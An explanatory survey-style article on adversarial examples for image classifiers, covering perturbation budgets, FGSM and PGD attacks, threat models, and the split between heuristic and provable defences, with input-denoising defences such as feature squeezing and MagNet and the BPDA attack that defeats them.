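# How adversarial defences for deep networks are classified: heuristic and provable methods in the survey literature

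## What is an adversarial example, and what must a defence achieve?

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model's answers correct when somebody deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks that classify images. Such a network takes in the brightness values of a picture, passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". It can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still return a wrong label after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences since they discovered this in 2013. Survey papers have tried to classify them, partly by where in the system they act and partly by the kind of evidence that supports them. How useful such a classification is depends on what a defence must achieve, which in turn depends on what the attacker can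 do.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns an input $x$ to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image, $x$ is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale or three per pixel (red, green, blue) in colour, usually scaled from 0 (lowest intensity) to 1 (highest). The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest number.

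Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights and written $\theta$, to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 if the correct class gets 90% and 2.3 if it gets 10%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes that shows which way to nudge each weight to make the loss fall. An attacker can instead leave the weights alone, compute the gradient with respect to the input $x$, written $\nabla_x L$, and nudge each pixel so that the loss rises.

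Researchers usually test defences on three sets of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is by far the hardest of the three.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make the network give a different label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of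 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet accuracy on those images was still 51%. The networks were therefore fragile only in particular directions, which random testing almost never hits.

The idea of an adversarial example is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier, and calls the whole class of such attacks "evasion attacks".

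Under the modern definition, an input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if $f(x') \neq y$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. An untargeted attacker seeks any wrong label, while a targeted attacker seeks a particular one, which is harder. Papers that propose defences should therefore report results against untargeted attacks, since a model that resists them also resists targeted attacks.

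The distance is nearly always one of three norms. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so a budget in $L_\infty$ caps each value's change separately and lets the attacker change all of them. $L_2$ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_0$ is the number of values changed, regardless of the size of each change. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count whole pixels for $L_0$, so changing both the red and blue values of one pixel counts as one change.

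Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 of the full range. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0, the lowest value an image allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, and both became standard. The MNIST budget can be much larger because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and a person can still read a digit when much of the image has turned grey.

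A sensible budget lets an attacker move each pixel by at most 0.5. With a larger budget, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues noticed that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so the attack used in that test must have been weak.

Norm budgets also describe real attackers poorly. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which 100 of the 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain turned out to be adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal perturbation. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise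 enough to test and because a model that fails under tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This seems right, but robustness within a norm budget is no evidence of robustness against a cropped image.

### A worked example

Why should changes of 3% matter at all? A linear classifier gives most of the answer. Let it compute a single score,

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

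and return "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is not. Changing the value $x_i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $w_i\delta_i$. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget who wants the score as low as possible will therefore lower $x_i$ by $\epsilon$ wherever its weight is positive and raise it by $\epsilon$ wherever its weight is negative. Every term then pulls the same way, and the score falls by

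$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If each weight has size 0.01, the weights sum to 30.72 in absolute value, and a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by about 0.96. No single value contributes more than about 0.0003 to this. If one reads the score as a probability in the standard logistic way, a picture with a score of 0.9 goes from 71% cat to 48%, and the label flips. (The full 0.96 requires that no pixel runs into 0 or 1 on the way.)

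If the attacker instead moves every value up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less. The worst case also depends on the norm. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the largest possible fall for the same weights is about 0.28. With an $L_0$ budget, the attacker would have to change about 32 whole pixels from one extreme to the other to lower the score by 0.96.

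The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which noted that the damage grows with the number of inputs while the $L_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays the same. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, perturbations with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argued that their usual building blocks make them behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. The success of attacks built on that assumption is decent evidence for it, but does not settle the cause. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) still listed the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, with more recent work pointing to the geometry of high-dimensional data and to a shortage of training examples.

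### Two standard attacks

For a deep network the attacker cannot simply read the right direction off the weights, but the gradient supplies a local substitute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss for each input value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, because an $L_\infty$ budget lets every value change by the full $\epsilon$. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ makes that full change in a single step. On a two-class linear classifier, FGSM is exactly the worst-case attack from the worked example. On an undefended MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, it cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at a budget of 0.3.

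One long step is crude, since the slopes at $x$ may no longer hold some way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and looks at the slopes afresh each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big).$$

The search begins at a random point $x_0$ within the budget around $x$, and its step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge, which for $L_\infty$ means clipping. For other norms, the steepest direction under that norm replaces the sign. For $L_2$, this is the gradient scaled to length 1. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can reach the edge and then move along it.

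To test how close PGD comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture is reasonable for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks they examined, but it gives no reason to think PGD comes close to the worst case on networks whose gradients are useless, which some defences produce.

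PGD fixes the budget and searches within it for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the other common benchmark, instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what he may change and by how much, and what he knows. There are three conventional settings for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Sometimes he gets the full list of probabilities, from which he can estimate gradients, and sometimes only the final label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box access lies in between. Ren and colleagues define a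 grey-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture but not its weights, whereas Vassilev and colleagues use the term for a range of partial knowledge, including an attacker who has the weights but not the training data.

A black-box attacker can also train a separate network, attack that one, and hope that the resulting examples fool the target too. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples carry over between models, though unevenly. Among six MNIST classifiers, examples made for one produced error rates of 2% to 87% on another.

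Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence must protect a network even when the attacker knows how the defence works. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which designers assume that the enemy knows the system and keep only a key secret. A legitimate secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because anyone can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. White-box evaluation, which gives the attacker full knowledge, is also more general, since a model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

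### What a defence has to show

Within its threat model, a defence aims to make the following quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

In words, this is the average, over all images, of the highest loss that an allowed change (measured by the distance $D$) can cause. A defence must also keep the classifier accurate, since one that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly stable but right only a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into this behaviour when they trained them against a strong attack.

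Sampling gives a good estimate of an average but can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Finding the exact worst case for a deep network usually takes too much computation, so most evaluations run an attack and count how many images the network still classifies correctly. A low count shows that the defence is weak, but a high count may mean either that the defence is strong or that the attack searched poorly.

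This is why defences need to be tested with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence, and restricted only by the threat model. Suppose the designer of the linear cat classifier above rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before computing the score. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does nothing. The defence would pass an off-the-shelf test perfectly. An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when choosing which way to change each value, and uses the signs of the weights as before. If the colour values are evenly spread, lowering one by 8 has no effect on its rounded value about three times in four, and lowers it by 32 the rest of the time. The average change is still 8, so the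 score still falls by about 0.96. The literature uses the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defence blocks the attacker's search in this way without removing the adversarial examples.

Reusing an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence is also not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that this was common and argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each has to fit the specific defence. Running several attacks, and counting the defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds, gives a stricter test, because two attacks that each fail on 60% of images may both fail on far fewer. However, if a defence claims robustness only up to an $L_2$ distance of 1.5, an adversarial example beyond that distance may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim.

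### The five families

The survey by Ren and colleagues supplies a convenient first list of the ways in which researchers have tried to meet this standard:

- Input denoising tries to remove the perturbation from the image before the classifier processes it.
- Randomisation adds chance to the input or the network, so that a carefully aimed perturbation acts more like ordinary noise.
- Feature denoising leaves the image alone and cleans up the intermediate values that the network computes from it.
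- Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly.
- Provable defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the answer on a given input, or can push the error rate above a stated level.

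## What separates a heuristic defence from a provable one?

Ren and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of defence by whether they have a theoretical guarantee of accuracy. A heuristic defence performs well against specific attacks but has no such guarantee, so a new attack may break it. A provable defence, which they also call "certified" or "certificated", guarantees a level of accuracy against a well-defined class of attacks. For instance, one early training method for two-layer networks guarantees that no attack with a perturbation budget of 0.1 can cause more than 35% error on MNIST.

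The vocabulary was already common by 2020, the year of Ren and colleagues' survey. In 2018, Sharad, Marson and colleagues sorted other people's defences by technique in *Mix'n'Squeeze*, a paper on adding random noise to images before classifying them. In their 2020 revision, they used "certified" and "heuristic" instead and called this "widely-adopted nomenclature".

The survey's full scheme has eight branches. The first four hold the five families already listed, with input and feature denoising as two halves of one branch:

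| Branch | What its defences do | Kind of evidence, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Train on adversarial examples, which may come from FGSM, PGD, other networks or a generative model | Heuristic |
| Randomisation | Transform the image at random, add noise, or randomly drop some of the network's internal values | Heuristic |
| Denoising | Clean the image with simple filters or generative models, or clean the internal features | Heuristic |
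| Provable defences | Bound the damage that any allowed attack can do | Provable |
| Weight-sparse networks | Set many of the network's weights to zero | Not stated |
| Nearest-neighbour defences | Compare an input, or the network's internal picture of it, with the closest training examples | Not stated |
| Bayesian defences | Treat the weights as random quantities, or model what images of each class look like | Not stated |
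| Consistency checks | Look for disagreement between the outputs for different parts of an input | Not stated |

Ren and colleagues describe the last four groups after the provable defences and do not classify them as heuristic or provable. Some would be hard to classify. For example, the work on nearest-neighbour classifiers includes theorems about how robust the method becomes as the number of training examples grows. These theorems go further than a test against attacks, but they do not guarantee robustness for any particular image.

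Seven of the eight branches are named after what the defence does or is built from, but "provable" describes what someone can show about the result, so it may not belong in the same list.

### An attack and a proof bound the same number

The true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Let $R$ be the set of such images among $n$ test images. Let $S$ be the set that the network still classifies correctly after every attack the testers tried, and let $C$ be the set that it classifies correctly and for which they have a proof of robustness. Every image in $C$ belongs to $R$, because the proof rules out all allowed attacks. Every image in $R$ belongs to $S$, because a truly robust image survives any attack, including the ones they tried. Therefore

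$$\frac{|C|}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|R|}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{n}.$$

The left-hand figure is the certified accuracy and the right-hand figure is the empirical robust accuracy.

Suppose that 560 of 1,000 test images survive every attack tried, and that 340 of those are proven robust. The true robust accuracy then lies between 34% and 56%. The network fails on 440 images, either because it misclassified them without an attack or because an attack succeeded. The other 220 are undecided, since they may be robust without a proof or vulnerable to an attack that nobody has found. Better attacks and proofs can narrow the range without any change to the network. If a better attack breaks 60 of the undecided images, the upper bound falls to 50%. If a better proof technique then covers another 100, the lower bound rises to 44%.

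Both figures describe these 1,000 images. If the images are a random sample, applying either figure to new images adds a sampling error of about three percentage points.

If an attack succeeds on an image that was certified against it, there is a mistake in the proof or the software. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a systematic review of certified robustness, that two groups of researchers found such mistakes. Some programs that were supposed to give exact answers ignored rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which an attacker could exploit to obtain false guarantees.

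The bounds also complicate one of Ren and colleagues' main conclusions, that certified defences perform much worse than adversarial training. Comparing one network's certified accuracy with another's empirical accuracy means comparing a lower bound with an upper bound. If a network has 56% empirical accuracy and no proof, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 56%, so it may be less robust than a network with 40% certified accuracy. The conclusion may still be right, but establishing it requires both kinds of test on both networks.

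### When can a verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image, its correct label and a budget, and outputs either "verified" or "not verified". Li and colleagues classify verifiers by how reliable each output is.

The output "verified" is what a guarantee rests on. Suppose that an adversarial example does exist within the budget. A deterministic verifier then always outputs "not verified". A probabilistic verifier does so with high probability:

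$$\Pr[\text{output is "not verified"}] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. The probability concerns the verifier's own random draws, not the choice of image or attack. It therefore does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through. It means that the verifier has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying an image that it should have rejected. Over 1,000 test images one would expect at most one false certificate, which hardly affects a certified accuracy of 34%.

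The output "not verified" is harder to interpret. It means that an adversarial example exists if the verifier is complete, but with an incomplete verifier it may mean only that the proof technique was too crude for this image. If "verified" counts as a positive result, deterministic verifiers have no false positives and complete verifiers have no false negatives.

The linear cat classifier from the previous section shows the difference. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ lowers its score by at most $30.72\,\epsilon$. A simple verifier can compute this bound and check whether it is smaller than the picture's score. For a cat picture with a score of 0.9, the bound is 0.84 at a budget of 7/255, so the verifier outputs "verified", and 0.96 at 8/255, so it outputs "not verified". Both outputs are correct provided that every pixel value can change by the full budget.

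Now suppose that a tenth of the values are already at the limit an attacker would push them towards. A perturbation of 8/255 can then lower the score by only 0.87, so the picture is robust. The simple verifier still outputs "not verified" because it ignores these limits. It is therefore incomplete, though deterministic. A verifier that took the limits into account would be complete.

Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by replacing the exact calculation with a cautious estimate of the worst case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) describes a complete verifier that repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. If the user stops it early, the bounds found so far are still valid, so the same program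 can also serve as an incomplete verifier.

The probabilistic verifiers that Li and colleagues review all rely on randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. Li and colleagues knew of no verifier that was both probabilistic and complete.

### What does a certificate cover?

In its usual form, a certificate is a statement about one input, one norm and one radius:

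$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The proof for the cat with a score of 0.9 does not apply to another cat with a score of 0.5, whose label an attacker can change with a budget of 5/255. It also does not cover an attacker who may recolour whole pixels, since recolouring about 32 of them is enough to make the network label the first cat a truck.

One can sometimes convert a certificate from one norm to another, but usually at a high price. If every value changes by at most $r$, the $L_2$ size of the change is at most $r\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. An $L_2$ certificate of radius 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image therefore also covers an $L_\infty$ budget of $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255, well short of the standard 8/255. (One group in Ren and colleagues' provable branch offers something different, a bound on the average loss over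 all data distributions close to the original one.)

A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a classifier that always answers "cat" qualifies for one on every image. Testers therefore count only the certified images that the network also labels correctly. Li and colleagues include correctness in their definition. Their verifier checks that every allowed input, including the original image, receives the true label.

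This works on a test set, where the labels are known. Sharad and colleagues object that it is unclear what a certificate offers for unseen data. Their objection is fair but slightly overstated. If a verifier shows that the prediction for an unlabelled image is stable within the budget, then an attacker who stayed within that budget cannot have changed the prediction, because the original image lies within the certified region and would have received the same label. However, the user cannot tell from the certificate whether that label is correct.

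Sharad and colleagues describe an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that exploits this gap. It makes a change that exceeds the norm budget but that a person still cannot notice. The network gives the altered image a wrong label, and the verifier certifies it because the label is stable in the region around the new image. Sharad and colleagues say that the attack bypasses certified defences. It does not refute any proof, because the proofs cover only changes within the norm budget. However, a system that treats every certified label as trustworthy will accept some wrong ones.

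### Does the line divide evidence or methods?

If "provable" describes evidence, researchers should be able to collect that evidence even for a network that wasn't designed with proof in mind. Li and colleagues' terminology allows for this. They separate evaluating a network, by attack or by verification, from improving it, by empirical defences such as adversarial training or by "robust training", which aims to raise the guaranteed accuracy. Under these definitions, a researcher can verify an adversarially trained network or attack one trained for certification.

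Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, did both. "Verification-agnostic" means that the training took no account of later proofs. They ran PGD attacks and two incomplete verifiers on the same networks, using 500 test images. One verifier used a linear approximation of the network, which is cheap. The other used a semidefinite approximation, which costs more computation but usually gives tighter bounds. Some of their results follow, with accuracies in per cent:

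| Network | Training | $L_\infty$ budget | After PGD | Certified (semidefinite) | Certified (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | For semidefinite proofs | 0.1 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| Small, MNIST | For linear proofs | 0.1 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Small, MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

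For the two networks trained for certification, comparing the certified accuracy with the accuracy under attack shows how loose the proof can be. With the semidefinite verifier, the certified accuracy is only about one percentage point below the accuracy after PGD. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy by only about one point at most.

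The small adversarially trained network in the third row has a certified accuracy of 91.0%, which exceeds even the empirical accuracy of the two networks trained for certification. Since certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and empirical accuracy is an upper bound, this network is provably more robust than the other two on these images, although adversarial training is the standard example of a heuristic defence. Dathathri and colleagues also obtained a certified accuracy of 28.0%, at a budget of 0.05, for a small MNIST network with ordinary training and no defence.

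The fourth row shows how much certified accuracy depends on the verifier. For the same weights, the linear method gave a certified accuracy of 0.4% and the semidefinite method gave 87.8%. A researcher with only the linear method might have concluded that the network only appeared robust.

So far, this favours the view that heuristic and provable defences differ in the evidence for them. But these networks are small, and the case for the opposite view depends on what happens as they grow. The large CIFAR-10 network in the last row has about 20,000 internal values, and its gap between attack and proof is already 31 points. A network with about half as many internal values and a slightly different training recipe had a gap of 13 points. Dathathri and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the gap widened further with size. A single verification on the convolutional networks could also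 take up to three hours on a graphics processor, though most finished sooner.

Li and colleagues, whose latest revision covers results up to August 2022, similarly found that complete verifiers could handle networks with up to about 100,000 neurons if those networks had been trained to be easy to verify. Without such training, the limit was about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers, which is small by CIFAR-10 standards. Most incomplete verifiers could not certify high robustness for empirically defended networks.

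The reason is that each verifier depends on particular properties of the network. Some need most neurons to stay either on or off throughout the allowed region, so that there are fewer cases to check. Others need the output to change slowly as the input changes, or the network to classify noisy images correctly. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training directly targets these properties. Robust training does, but usually only for the verifier its designers have in mind. In the first row of the table, for example, the linear verifier certifies 39.5% on a network trained for semidefinite proofs, less than half of what the matching verifier certifies.

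In practice, the training method largely determines which proofs will succeed. For a large network, "heuristic" tends to mean that a useful proof is infeasible, not just that nobody has attempted one. Ren and colleagues therefore had good practical reasons to give provable defences their own branch. But a network's place on the heuristic side does not imply that it is less robust, because an incomplete verifier's failure to prove robustness does not show that an attack exists.

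Adversarial training is also the easiest heuristic defence to verify afterwards, because it changes only the network's weights. A defence that passes the image through a generative model adds a second network to analyse. One that resizes the image at random does not compute a fixed function of its input, so a deterministic certificate would have to hold for every possible resizing.

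## Can the perturbation be removed from the input?

Input denoising puts a preprocessor $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, so that the system returns $f(g(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. If $g$ removes the perturbation and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, the classifier never receives an adversarial example. This approach is appealing largely because the classifier, which may be large or belong to someone else, doesn't need to be retrained, and the designer doesn't have to guess which attack will be used. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, counted the second point as an advantage over adversarial training, which prepares a network for the particular attack used to train it.

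Researchers have built $g$ from fixed image filters, from generative models that move an image closer to normal data, and, since 2022, from diffusion models.

### Fixed filters

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed that images carry more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers can exploit the excess. They tested two kinds of filter to reduce it. The first reduces colour depth to $i$ bits by multiplying each value by $2^i-1$, rounding to a whole number and dividing by $2^i-1$. With one bit, every grey pixel becomes black or white, so changing a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect on the filtered image. The second smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes the isolated extreme pixels that an $L_0$ attack produces.

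Xu and colleagues tested the filters with up to eleven attacks on 100 images per dataset, using an attacker who knew the classifier but not the filter. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked similar filters with full knowledge of them, looking for the smallest $L_2$ change that caused an error. They succeeded on every image in all four settings below, so their last column gives the average distortion they needed.

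| Filter | Dataset | Accuracy under unaware attacks, without and with filter (%) | Clean accuracy, without and with filter (%) | Mean $L_2$ distortion of adaptive attack, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit colour | MNIST | 13.0 → 62.7 | 99.4 → 99.3 | 1.38 → 3.86 |
| 2×2 median | MNIST | 13.0 → 48.1 | 99.4 → 99.3 | 1.38 → 1.57 |
| 3×3 median | MNIST | 13.0 → 55.3 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 1.38 → 1.29 |
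| 2×2 median | CIFAR-10 | 2.3 → 77.3 | 94.8 → 89.3 | 0.214 → 0.205 |

The median filter that looked best on CIFAR-10 gave no protection once the attacker differentiated through it as part of the network. Rounding increased the distortion the attacker needed, nearly tripling it on MNIST and raising it from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10 when colours were reduced to 3 bits. Rounding has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran their search on the network without rounding, checked after each step whether the rounded image was misclassified, and kept the successful image closest to the original from several random starts.

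Xu and colleagues proposed a detector rather than a single filter as a defence. They pointed out that an attacker could set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, which looks plain grey to a person, and the one-bit filter would turn the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the original image with those for each filtered copy, adds up the absolute differences to get a score between 0 and 2, and rejects the image if any score passes a threshold. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of legitimate images, it caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attackers were again unaware of the defence.

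He and colleagues evaded a two-filter version of the detector with every image they tried. On CIFAR-10 the mean distortion was 0.601, and their adversarial examples had a lower average score (0.168) than the originals (0.225), so the scores give the detector little basis for telling them apart. The MNIST result is weaker than they suggest. The distortion rose to 4.76, over three times the undefended figure, and the average score of 0.209 is below the threshold of 0.3076 that they took from Xu and colleagues' earlier experiments but above the 0.0029 that Xu and colleagues later adopted. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks were enough to evade the joint detector.

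Guo and colleagues took filtering to ImageNet. Three of their five transformations were simple: rounding colours to 3 bits, JPEG compression, and averaging the predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuild the image. Total variation minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and then looks for the smoothest image $z$ that agrees with the ones it kept:

$$\min_z \; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z).$$

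Here $M$ is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the rest, $\odot$ multiplies position by position, $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on smoothness. Image quilting rebuilds the image from 5×5 tiles, using a library of a million tiles cut from clean training images. For each place, it chooses at random among the ten closest matches. The result contains no pixels from the attacker's image, but the attacker can still influence which tiles are chosen.

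Guo and colleagues measured a perturbation's size as its $L_2$ length divided by the image's. At 6%, their networks, retrained on images transformed by cropping, total variation or quilting, classified 31% to 50% of attacked images correctly, compared with 65% to 70% without an attack. Combining the three transformations gave 51.5% accuracy against DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest class boundary, compared with 1.8% for a network trained on adversarial examples from several models. The need to retrain makes these defences less appealing in practice.

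Guo and colleagues saw it as a strength of the two rebuilding methods that they were random and hard to differentiate. They had also criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, yet the attacker in their own tests had the network's weights but did not know that the input was being transformed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested the transformations on 1,000 ImageNet images against an attacker who knew about them. With a perturbation budget of 1%, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy under the strongest transformation fell to 0%, and the network gave every image the wrong label that the attacker had chosen in advance.

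### Why the gradient tests misled

The chain rule of calculus shows what goes wrong when a tester runs PGD on $f(g(x))$. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)},$$

where $J_g(x)$, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each output value of $g$ responds to each input value. For rounding, the table is full of zeros almost everywhere, which is why FGSM did nothing in the cat example. Quilting has the same trouble, because a small change to a pixel either leaves the choice of tile alone or makes it jump.

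Preprocessors that run an optimisation loop fail differently. Their Jacobian is a product of many matrices, one for each step, and long products tend to vanish or explode. Over 50 steps, scaling the signal by 0.8 each time leaves about a hundred-thousandth of it, while scaling it by 1.2 makes it grow about 9,000-fold. In both cases PGD moves without useful direction, and the tester records a high accuracy.

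Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced, keeps the real preprocessor when computing the classifier's output and swaps in a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. A denoiser is supposed to return almost the same picture, $g(x) \approx x$, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that it does nothing:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

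The attacker filters the current image, computes the direction that increases the classifier's loss at the filtered version, and moves the unfiltered image in that direction. The attacker in the cat example did this by ignoring the rounding when choosing directions. Each direction is slightly wrong, so the search usually needs more steps. The forward computation must still use the real preprocessor. The attack on PixelDefend, one of the defences below, failed completely when the substitute replaced the preprocessor in both the forward and backward computations.

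BPDA creates a dilemma for designers of preprocessors. A preprocessor that leaves ordinary photographs intact does almost nothing to its input, so BPDA's simple substitute approximates it accurately. One that changes images heavily is harder to approximate, but it also lowers clean accuracy, as Guo and colleagues found when they applied quilting to a classifier that had not been trained on quilted images. There is no proof that every preprocessor must fail in one of these ways.

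### Learned projections

A fixed filter treats all images alike, but a generative model can learn what images of a given kind look like. Researchers hoped to use such a model to move an attacked image back to the nearest plausible one. They reasoned that natural images occupy a thin surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel arrays, and that adversarial perturbations push an image off it.

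Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images reconstructs them well and unusual images badly. MagNet rejects an input if its reconstruction error is too large and otherwise passes the reconstruction to the classifier. Neither step needs adversarial examples for training, so the defence does not depend on a particular attack. Meng and Chen conceded that an attacker who knew all the weights could attack the whole system as if it were a single classifier. They therefore claimed security only when the autoencoders' weights are secret, and had the system pick an autoencoder at random from a collection.

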